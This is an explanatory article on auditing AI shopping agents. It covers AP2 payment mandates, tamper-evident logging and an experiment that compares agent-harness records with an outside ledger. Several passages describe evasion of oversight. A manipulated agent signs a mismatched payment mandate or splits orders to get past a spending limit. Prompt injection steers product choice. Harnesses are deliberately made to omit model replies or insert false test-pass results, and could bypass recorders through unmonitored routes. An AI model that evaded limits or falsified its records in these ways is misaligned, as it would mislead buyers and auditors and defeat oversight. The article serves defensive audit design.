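The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider verifies the signature on the open mandate and confirms that the key named in it signed the closed one. It then checks the limits. The payee is on the list, 28000 is below 29999 and the mandate has not expired, so the provider releases a payment token, a code that stands in for the card details.

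The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop hashes the basket again and compares the result with the hash in the mandate. It finds its own name among the allowed merchants, matches the two products against the line items, and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

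Suppose the agent chooses racket-5530 at $266 instead. With the balls, delivery and $24 in tax, the basket costs $320. The credential provider compares 32000 with 29999, refuses to release a token and sends back a signed receipt with an error, so the order stops.

The shop's own test would not have stopped it, because Racket-5530 is on the approved list and the checkout mandate contains no price limit. One benefit of this split is that the shop need not learn the user's spending limit, unless it also processes its own payments. The drawback is that enforcing the limit depends on a check by the credential provider or the card network.

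A manipulated agent might try to evade that check by signing a payment mandate for $280 to go with the $320 basket. The credential provider would probably not notice, because it receives only a hash of the basket. The payment processor has to catch the mismatch. AP2 requires it to verify that the payment fits the basket, but allows it some freedom in how.

The agent could also place the $280 order twice. Each order would pass the amount test, but together they would cost $560, which breaks the limit of "under $300 in total". AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt, and it advises using ordinary code to guard the agent's key. But this rule binds the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject the second order but are not required to. A more careful encoding could use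 the budget constraint, which makes the checker keep a running total. A budget of $299.99 would block the second order whatever the agent did.

If the buyer disputes a charge, someone has to bring the mandates and receipts together. AP2 sets out the steps:

1. Verify the checkout mandate by the same rules as the merchant.
2. Compute the hash of the signed basket afresh.
3. Check that the payment mandate refers to the same basket.
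4. Check that each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

Everything matches for the $280 order, so the documents support the claim that it came from the right shop, contained approved products and cost less than $300. They do not help the buyer if she complains that the racket broke on the second day.

The $320 order should leave only a record of a refusal. If the credential provider skipped its check and the charge went through, the documents would contain a limit of 29999 cents that the user approved and a payment of 32000 cents that the agent signed. They would contradict the claim that the agent kept to the limit and identify the provider as a party that should have refused. An auditor who followed AP2's procedure exactly could miss this. For the payment mandate, the procedure refers to the payment processor's rules, which test whether the payment fits the basket,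 and a $320 payment fits a $320 basket. The auditor should also apply the credential provider's rules, which test the payment against the user's limit.

### What the specification leaves out

AP2 does not cover how an agent turns the user's words into a mandate. A language model does this interpreting, and the later checks do not catch its mistakes. If the agent took "under $300 in total" to mean the price before tax and delivery, it might draft a limit of $350, and a basket of $340 would then pass every check.

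The safeguard is that the agent must tell the user how it has interpreted her request, and she must approve that interpretation. Someone in a hurry may approve it without reading closely. AP2 describes its evidence as non-repudiable, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed, and here that would count against her. The record would show that she authorized $350, but not the sentence she typed. To prove the agent's mistake, she would need the chat log, such as the record of prompts that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose.

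AP2 also does not specify how long anyone must keep the evidence, how a party to a dispute can obtain it, or how an adjudicator should use it. It lists the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the shopping agent, credential provider, card network and payment processor as possible sources of the payment documents. The user is not on either list, so in practice she would have to ask the operator, the shop or her wallet. AP2 notes that an automatic way to fetch a checkout mandate would be very useful and suggests looking it up by the transaction's identifier, but it does not define a method.

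The current version also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it would be of little help to the traveller with the unwanted business-class ticket, whose request passed through three agents.

VI has a similar gap. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer promises an audit trail that lets all parties resolve a dispute quickly and fairly (Fourez, 2026), but the specification lists dispute resolution as out of scope.

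### A valid signature on a poor choice

A mandate can show that the agent was allowed to make a purchase, but not that the purchase was sensible. If the agent chose the $229 racket because a product page contained a hidden instruction for agents to prefer it, while a sturdier racket on the approved list cost $120, every signature would still be valid and the purchase would still meet every constraint. An operator that earned commission on more expensive rackets could steer its agent toward them and leave the same documents. Mandates have no field for the alternatives the agent looked at or for its reasons.

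AP2's list of threats includes an agent that prompt injection has led to choose a malicious or poor product. The merchant's signature fixes what is on offer, and the user's limits bound the damage even when the model chooses badly. AP2's rationale is that a model's output is too ambiguous and unpredictable to be the basis for trust in a payment, while signed limits do not depend on the model behaving well. For the racket buyer, the worst result of a single order is a bad racket, from a shop she picked, for $299.99. She is much better protected than if she gave the agent her card number.

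The protection depends on how tight the limits are. A list of three rackets leaves the agent little room to do harm, but someone has to compile the list, and a user who checks it properly has done much of the shopping herself. Looser limits save her that work but give a manipulated agent more freedom. The same documentation also overstates the protection by presenting signed intent as the answer to agents that "hallucinate" and buy the wrong thing. The limits stop purchases that fall outside them, but they don't prevent a wrong choice from an approved list or correct limits that the agent drafted wrongly and the user approved.

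A record of the agent's reasoning might not fill the gap, since it could be as unreliable as the agent's summary in the chat window. Evidence about the alternatives, such as the other rackets the shop displayed and their prices at the time, would be more useful for judging the choice. That evidence belongs in a log, which mandates were not meant to replace.

### Adoption, and the argument over who pays

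Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and two of the alliance's working groups are to continue developing the standard. Mastercard opened VI to outside contributors from the start and announced plans to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. According to the FIDO Alliance, VI draws on the alliance's standards for the fingerprint or face check a user completes to approve a mandate.

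AP2 also works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for how agents and shops exchange baskets and orders. Once a shop and an agent's platform have both declared support for AP2, UCP requires the shop to refuse to complete any order that arrives without a checkout mandate. Otherwise an agent could escape its limits by leaving the mandate out. However, AP2's documentation describes purchases fully delegated to agents as something for the near future, and its sample programs use mock payment companies.

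EMVCo, the body that maintains technical standards for payment cards, is working on a further layer. It published a draft, "EMV Agentic Payments—Framework for Specifications", at the start of September 2026 and asked for comments by the end of the month. According to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), the draft focuses on cases where a user's intent "needs to be managed over time". It is a basis for possible specifications, and card companies do not yet have rules to follow.

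*Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that six banks have jointly called for an auditable record of what a customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer gave it, and what happened before and after payment. AP2's mandates cover the authority and the payment, but not what follows, such as a late delivery or a refund. They also leave out the original request, partly because AP2's designers want to protect the privacy of users' conversations with their agents. To satisfy the banks, somebody would have to link the mandates to both the agent's log and the shop's delivery records.

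Some in the industry think the banks took an interest in standards late. Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for purchases by agents in September 2026, but Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that other payment companies were already moving ahead. The same week, Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and that the technology might outpace consumer protections.

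A panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, discussed this problem in November. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. A $320 charge looks the same to the bank whether the shopper set a limit of $300 or $500. AP2 could give the bank that limit, because it allows an agent or wallet to forward the payment mandate to the card network and the bank, but it does not require this for every purchase.

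A bank that could see the limit would still need a rule about who bears the loss. AP2 provides evidence to the card networks but leaves that decision to them. Those who could bear the loss include the user who approved the mandate, the agent's operator, the credential provider that should have refused and the shop that took the money. Gaughan, quoted in PaymentsJournal, expects banks will probably end up responsible, at least from a regulatory standpoint.

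American Express has volunteered to cover errors involving a buyer's agent, according to Gebb, who described the company's tools for agent purchases in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. One of Gebb's examples was an instruction to buy a product if it costs less than $300. A buyer with Amex's guarantee has less need to prove anything.

Other large banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. By October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Regulators are now reportedly looking at how banks assign liability when agents are involved. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) describes the issue as one of fairness, which a signed mandate cannot settle on its own. If a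 customer approved a limit that her agent had drafted wrongly, the mandate would prove her approval, but the regulator would still have to decide whether she should pay for the agent's mistake.

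## How can a log be protected against later changes?

A signed mandate fixes what the racket buyer authorized, but the log of what her agent did usually sits on the operator's servers, where an employee, an intruder or the operator itself could edit it after she complains. Cryptography can make the log tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it later can detect a change, but it cannot prevent the change. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* points out that only hardware that cannot overwrite its own output, such as a printer or a write-once disk, stops someone from deleting entries.

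### Hash chains

The simplest protection is an append-only file. The logging software can add lines at the end but has no command for changing or removing earlier ones. Nian and colleagues put this at level 1 on their 0-to-3 integrity scale. An append-only file protects against accidental changes and changes by ordinary users, but a server administrator can bypass the logging software and edit the file directly.

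A hash chain, their level 2, makes such an edit visible. The software stores each entry with a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i-1})
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the agent placed an order for $312 and the operator later changed the total to $292. The hashes here are invented and only four characters long.

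| i | Entry | Original h_i | h_i after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01:05 open_basket | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02:14 place_order total=312.00, changed to 292.00 | b840 | 19f3 |
| 3 | 10:02:16 save_receipt | 55da | e20c |
| 4 | 10:02:21 end_run | 0f96 | a37b |

An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 19f3, but the file still contains b840, so something has changed. The operator could replace b840 with 19f3, but then the third hash would no longer match, and correcting the third would break the fourth. The fourth is the last, so once the operator replaces it with a37b, the file passes every test. The chain only forces a forger to recompute every hash from the edited entry onward, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for a log this short.

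*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents with a chained log, acknowledges that if someone with administrator rights rewrites the whole log table, only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere can reveal the change. Someone can hide deletions in the same way. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, gives the example of an operator who deletes an embarrassing day's records and then recomputes the chain's hashes, leaving a file that is still internally consistent.

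### Signatures and changing keys

If the operator signs the latest hash, an intruder without the private key can rewrite the chain but cannot sign the new final hash. The operator has the key, so it can do both. Nian and colleagues place signed entries at the highest level of their scale, yet an operator could rewrite its log, sign the result and still qualify. They do warn that signing a log late proves nothing about what happened to it before then.

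Signing each entry separately leaves another gap. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) explains that someone can still delete records, reorder them or create new ones after the fact, even though every record passes its own signature check.

An intruder who takes over the logging machine may also find the key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a defence that requires little computation, in which the key changes after every entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A_0, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. For entry j, the logging machine uses key A_j to compute an authentication code over the hash chain so far. Only someone with the same key can produce or check that code. The logging machine then computes the next key by hashing the current one, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

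An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds A_501 but cannot work out any of the earlier keys, because nobody can feasibly reverse a hash. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements for them. The trusted machine can regenerate every key from A_0, so it will detect the damage the next time it receives the log.

The method does not protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. It also depends on the machine erasing its old keys, and an operator who planned to cheat would keep A_0. The method therefore suits an honest operator who is worried about intruders. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume instead that nobody can trust the log's keeper at any point, which is closer to the position of a user in a dispute with the operator.

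### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

A user in that position needs someone other than the log's keeper to hold a checkpoint, which is a fingerprint of the whole log at one moment. For a hash chain, the number of entries and the latest hash are enough. If the operator had emailed the buyer "4 entries, 0f96" with her order confirmation, the rewritten log ending in a37b would not match that checkpoint.

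*tlog cosignature*, a specification for such checkpoints, shows one as a few lines of text containing the log's name and size, a hash, and one or more signatures. The operator's signature stops the operator from claiming that the buyer made the checkpoint up.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the operator issued it. If the operator issued one checkpoint a day, at midnight, it would have almost fourteen hours to alter the entry for the 10:02 order. Mih's draft has operators declare in advance how often they will issue checkpoints, which makes a missing one easier to notice. Even a prompt checkpoint cannot show that the entries were true or complete to begin with.

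### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data when the log is long. To confirm that one order is in the log covered by a checkpoint, the buyer would need the data for every later entry, including other customers' entries if they share the log. Crosby and Wallach calculate that a chain might need 800 MB to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, while their tree-based log needs 3 KB for the same proof.

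The underlying structure is a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until one remains. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                      root
           L1234                 L5678
       L12       L34         L56       L78
     L1   L2   L3   L4     L5   L6   L7   L8
```

L3 is the hash of entry 3, L34 is the hash of L3 and L4 together, and so on up to the root, which goes into the checkpoint. Suppose the racket order is entry 3. The operator sends the buyer that entry and three hashes: L4, L12 and L5678. Her laptop does the rest:

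1. Hash entry 3 to get L3.
2. Hash L3 with L4 to get L34.
3. Hash L12 with L34 to get L1234.
4. Hash L1234 with L5678 and compare the result with the root in her checkpoint.

If anyone has changed the total in entry 3, L3 will be different and so will every hash above it, including the root. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of n entries contains about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

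The buyer can also use the tree to check that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose she saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends her a consistency proof made up of L1234, L56 and L78. She first hashes L1234 with L56 and compares the result with the old checkpoint. She then hashes L56 with L78, hashes L1234 with that result, and compares the final hash with the new checkpoint. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. An edit to entry 3 between the two checkpoints would have changed L1234, so no single value of L1234 would fit both.

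Merkle trees were already familiar, but Crosby and Wallach added an efficient way to compare versions of a growing log whose keeper might be lying. They also showed how to attach summaries to the tree so that the keeper can prove that a search result is complete. The buyer could then request all her agent's purchases and confirm that the operator had left out none that were logged. The same summaries let a keeper prove that it deleted only entries it was allowed to delete under agreed rules, which may ease the conflict between permanent logs and people's right to have data erased.

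### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, one with the $312 order for the buyer and one with a $292 order for a regulator. Both would receive valid inclusion proofs and see a log that only grew. Researchers call this equivocation or a split view, and nobody can detect it by examining only one version.

The buyer and the regulator can detect conflicting versions of the log by comparing checkpoints. If two signed checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator has no innocent explanation. If the sizes differ, they can demand a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce for conflicting versions. Crosby and Wallach propose that users pass each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, for example through a gossip protocol, in which computers forward the checkpoints they receive to one another. The method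 needs at least one honest auditor, and it fails if nobody checks.

Few users will contact a regulator to compare hashes, so some logs rely on witnesses to do this automatically. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying a consistency proof from the last one it signed for that log. One honest witness is enough to show that the version of the log it sees is append-only. However, an operator could show different versions to different witnesses, so ruling out this kind of split view takes several witnesses.

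If a log has three witnesses and the buyer accepts a checkpoint only when two of them have signed it, two conflicting checkpoints would need four signatures in total. At least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. In general, if a user requires signatures from N of M witnesses, at least 2N − M witnesses must break the rules for two conflicting checkpoints to be accepted. With 10 signatures required from 15 witnesses, the operator would need at least five dishonest witnesses.

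Witnesses do not look at a log's entries, so one could witness an agent log without seeing anyone's address or purchases, and the same witness can serve almost any kind of log. Transparency.dev describes a witness network that has placed 15 purpose-built devices with custodians. However, a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so the network is less independent than one might expect from the number of devices.

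### Certificate Transparency

The best evidence that these methods work at scale comes from website certificates. A certificate is a file, signed by an organization called a certificate authority, that links a public key to a website's address. A careless or hacked authority might give a criminal a certificate for a bank's address. Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, has authorities submit certificates to public Merkle tree logs, so the bank can watch for certificates it never requested.

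Certificate Transparency logs have become very large. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its original-style logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run. That design also let a log issue a signed receipt immediately and add the certificate later, usually with a 24-hour deadline, which several important logs missed. An operator that gave users receipts for their agents' actions could also fail to add the records it had promised, so an inclusion proof, which shows that a record is already in the log, is safer than a receipt.

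Let's Encrypt scheduled its original-style logs to shut down at the end of February 2026. Their replacements add each certificate before issuing the receipt and store the tree as plain files that are easy to copy. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* puts the cost of running the first such log at about $10,000 a year. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed on behalf of Google's Chrome team dropping the requirement that certificates have a receipt from an original-style log. By then, three operators had new-style logs that Chrome accepted.

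Chrome's rules are a large part of why the system works. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, they have required authorities to log every certificate for public websites since 15 June 2026. Google also monitors the logs themselves. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes automatic checks that each log is reachable and its tree is consistent, with engineers who aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Apple also enforces its own rules. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that certificates relying on either of two new DigiCert logs did not work on Apple devices because Apple had not yet accepted those logs. The same post mentions that SSLMate, a company that monitors the logs, keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database.

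The next version of web certificates will have logging built in. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) describes a design in which an authority signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, and each website sends browsers an inclusion proof. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that this makes it impossible to issue a certificate without logging it. The design also avoids sending several large post-quantum signatures every time a browser connects. Google plans the first public certificates of this kind for early 2027 and wants to admit more authorities in the third quarter. An agent operator that has to move to post-quantum signatures could likewise use fewer of them by signing one root for a whole batch of actions.

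The first benefit is harder to achieve with agent logs. A browser can refuse a certificate that no log contains, but a shop will normally accept an order whether or not the agent's operator logged it. An agent's actions are also mostly private, unlike certificates. An operator could publish its checkpoints, but only the user, or someone she authorizes, could properly inspect the entries about her.

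### Logs for agents in 2026

Several recent systems apply these methods to agents. They add little delay, though the published timings measure quite different things.

Aegis, the program that Nian and colleagues used to intercept tool calls, links its records in a SHA-256 chain and signs them. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These times include a network round trip and the policy check, and hashing probably accounts for very little of them. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls inside the operating system, reports that adding a record to a hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its recording library handles about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times as long as recording without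 protection, but still very short compared with a model call.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of the steps described so far. The recorder writes each action in a fixed binary format, because the same price written as 259.0 and 259.00 would produce different hashes. It then chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them, and publishes a hash of each tree's root on a blockchain. Recording an event takes a median of about 48 microseconds, most of it spent on the hash chain. Preparing the blockchain entry takes about 30 milliseconds per batch, but a real deployment could do this in the background.

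Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the edits but missed the one to the last entry, which has no successor. Adding the trees detected all ten. These edits left the other stored hashes unchanged. When the researchers instead produced a second, internally consistent history, as a determined forger would, the chain and the trees detected none of the ten attempts, while comparison with the published hashes detected all of them.

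In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers, where no company keeps a log for them. Zhang's program, PunkGo, checks each action against the agent's permissions and a resource budget before adding it to a Merkle tree like those used to log certificates. Checking and recording an action takes 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, most of it spent on storage. An inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries is 448 bytes, as the theory predicts, but takes 19 milliseconds to generate because the program loads every hash first. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical for the same reason. PunkGo also doesn't log actions that it refuses for lack of permission, so the computer's owner could not see from the log that an agent had kept trying to exceed its permissions.

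| System | What the timing covers | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Adding a record to a hash chain | 0.73 µs |
| *AuditWeave* | Recording one event with integrity protection | About 22 µs |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Formatting, chaining and batching | About 48 µs |
| PunkGo | Permission and budget checks, storage, tree update | 0.7–1.3 ms |
| Aegis | Whole interception, with network round trip and policy check | 8.3 ms |

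Halo-record, the subject of Zorz's article, is a small open-source package by Brian Kuan. It writes each tool call, model call or approval as a line in a hash-chained file. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw arguments, and a customer can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. An outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash, to catch anyone who alters records and recomputes the hashes. Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial reason to stress the need for one. He is still right that a witness run by the vendor gives the vendor's customers no proof. Most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

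Most of these systems lack an outside party. PunkGo can export checkpoints in a standard format but has no witness to receive them, and Zhang says that PunkGo does not defend against someone with full control of the computer. *aiAuthZ* provides the latest hash but leaves operators to store it elsewhere. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log of policy decisions as a local evidence mechanism because the log has no witness or gossip.

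### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single computer can change past entries unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' logs to a blockchain, as Agent Flight Recorder does. This means publishing a checkpoint on the blockchain while keeping the log itself elsewhere. Each anchor in Agent Flight Recorder holds a 32-byte hash and a pointer to the previous anchor.

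An ordinary witness can also hold 32 bytes, but Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that with a blockchain, the two sides of a dispute need not have agreed on a witness beforehand. This could matter to the traveller with the unwanted business-class ticket, because the companies behind the three agents may never have chosen a common auditor. The anchor also survives if the operator goes out of business.

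The operator and the verifier must still agree on which blockchain account belongs to the operator. Otherwise, the operator could anchor a second history from another account. An operator can also delay its anchors, and no one will notice unless someone is monitoring them. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a witnessed log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already trust the same auditor. They compared these options in theory but did not test them against each other.

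The price of anchoring depends on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, each anchor uses on a test network. Assuming typical prices for gas and for Ethereum's currency, they estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. That is $6.89 per anchor on the main network and about a quarter of a cent on the cheaper one. At one event per second, events could be changed without detection for up to 100 seconds before their batch was anchored. A single racket errand would not fill a batch, so an operator would have to pool many users' actions or close batches at fixed intervals.

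For that errand, emailing the buyer a signed checkpoint would give her most of the same protection for free. With either method, someone has to keep the log. If the operator loses it and nobody has a copy, the buyer can use the anchor to prove that a log existed, but not to find out what her agent ordered.

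## Does it matter who writes the log?

A checkpoint cannot show the racket buyer a second order that the harness never logged. Both fraud and ordinary faults cause such gaps. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that for about four weeks in 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents did not log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication and logging settings. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (OECD, 2025) describes another Microsoft fault, since fixed, that left gaps in the audit log.

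### Two histories with the same log

Suppose her agent ordered the racket and balls for $259 on Monday and the harness logged the order. The claim that the agent spent under $300 that day would be true. If the agent had also ordered a $120 bag from another shop and the harness had not logged it, the total would be $379 and the claim would be false, but the log would be identical, including every hash.

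An auditor who has only the log must give the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". Zhao proves a general version of this for every rule an auditor might use. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. No sound rule can return "supported" if the agent could have broken the policy without changing any independent record the rule uses.

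A signature can't distinguish the two histories, because the operator signs only the entries it has, and the bag is not among them in either case. The same is true of a hash chain and of a checkpoint held by an outside witness. An independent record helps only if it covers the kind of action that the claim is about. The buyer's card statement would distinguish the two histories, because the second includes an extra charge, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had signed her up for marketing emails, since signing up costs nothing.

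The proof assumes a simplified model. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge what they write. An approval recorded under a person's account came from that person. A record that counts as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.

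The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous to the operator, since a real harness could invent entries too. But invented entries would only add to the histories an auditor has to rule out, so the conclusion still holds. The assumptions about independent writers are harder to meet. Zhao treats a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it, which is reasonable when a firm checks its own agent. A customer or regulator who distrusts the whole firm would have to count the gateway as part of the audited party, and would then have no independent record.

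Even an independent record may not be enough. If an email never passes through the gateway, the gateway's log won't include it, so supporting a claim about what an agent did also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

Another way to expose omissions is to fix in advance what the records should contain. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu (2026) committed to a list of 30 test assignments before any ran. When Zhu withheld the final receipt for one assignment, the verifier reported coverage as inconclusive. An operator could similarly number its users' errands, so that a missing errand would leave a visible gap. It could not list the actions within an errand in advance, because the agent chooses them as it goes.

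### What readers could learn from a harness's own record

Dai and colleagues tested these ideas on programming agents. They began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software packages that supply a harness. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote records. Thirteen kept no record that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log, one of them with a checksum. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so it provides little evidence about commercial shopping agents.

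The researchers then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record during its runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

The main experiment used five harnesses and fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Each harness attempted each task twice, for up to seven minutes. Dai and colleagues did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they tested on only three of the harnesses.

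Three language models and a panel of human volunteers read the records, along with the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 91% of the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When given only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%. So a harness's record is very useful for working out what went wrong, as long as it is accurate.

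The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages that supported its answer and mark which ones were backed by more than the agent's own words. A fixed rule then identified who wrote each quotation, which showed that the models had overstated the share of corroborated evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

They also struggled to notice tampering. Dai and colleagues made altered copies of 115 records, each with one passage removed, changed or added.

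| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three volunteers | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records, so an auditor could not rely on its warnings. Claude was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. The researchers had fixed their altering script five times, until a model given both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one.

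Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. A more capable reader might spot more of the clumsy edits, but Zhao's argument applies to every reader when an omission leaves exactly the record that an honest run would have left.

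### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every process that started and every file that changed. They call the combined records the ledger.

Software then compares the entries in the two accounts. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, while anything that appears only in the harness's record was fabricated or changed. The comparison needs a short rule for each record format and exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as an error message.

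| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from the Claude runs | 98 of 115 | Not measured, because the software could see the originals |
| Held-out copies from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
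| Same rules on the two remaining harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the most convincing, because the researchers committed to every rule and exemption before the records existed. The false-alarm figure for the held-out records is weaker, since they wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. The software flagged each of 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared them with ledgers from different tasks, so the rules are not too lax to flag anything.

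The overhead was modest. Recording the traffic with the model added about a millisecond per call. The ledger took up slightly more space than the records it was used to check, and nearly three times as much in the form the researchers used.

#### The gap in SWE-agent's records

The software also correctly reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered GPT-5.5 records. All 15 came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers had run as released.

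SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also left out calls with unsupported arguments and the resulting rejections. In a full count, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing, spread over 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs, though each record looked complete and orderly.

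The harness had refused nearly all of these calls, so the log was mostly missing attempts rather than completed actions. Attempts can still matter. A shopping harness with the same fault could leave out every attempt the agent made to exceed the buyer's limit. Across 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The problem may therefore be uncommon, but an auditor who has only the record cannot tell whether it is misleading.

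#### How an agent could get past the ledger

The ledger contains only what passes through its recorders. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the recorder, and denied it access to the part of the database that held the outside record. No other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Without such isolation, a harness could contact a model or a website by another route and leave no entry in either account. Isolation is easier for programming tasks that need no internet access than for a shopping agent, whose recorder would have to cover all of its connections to shops.

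A harness could also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record. The researchers created this case by changing failed test results to passes before either the model or the record received them, so the log of model traffic contained the false results too. The other recorder had stored each test's exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and these codes exposed the false results in all 11 runs where they occurred. If a shopping harness told its model that an order had cost $259 when the shop charged $312, only a record made at the shop or the bank would reveal the difference.

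The last tool result of a run is also vulnerable to tampering, because the harness may never send it back to the model. The ledger would contain only the exit code, so it couldn't be used to detect a change to the result's text. If an agent stopped as soon as an order went through, that result could be the shop's confirmation.

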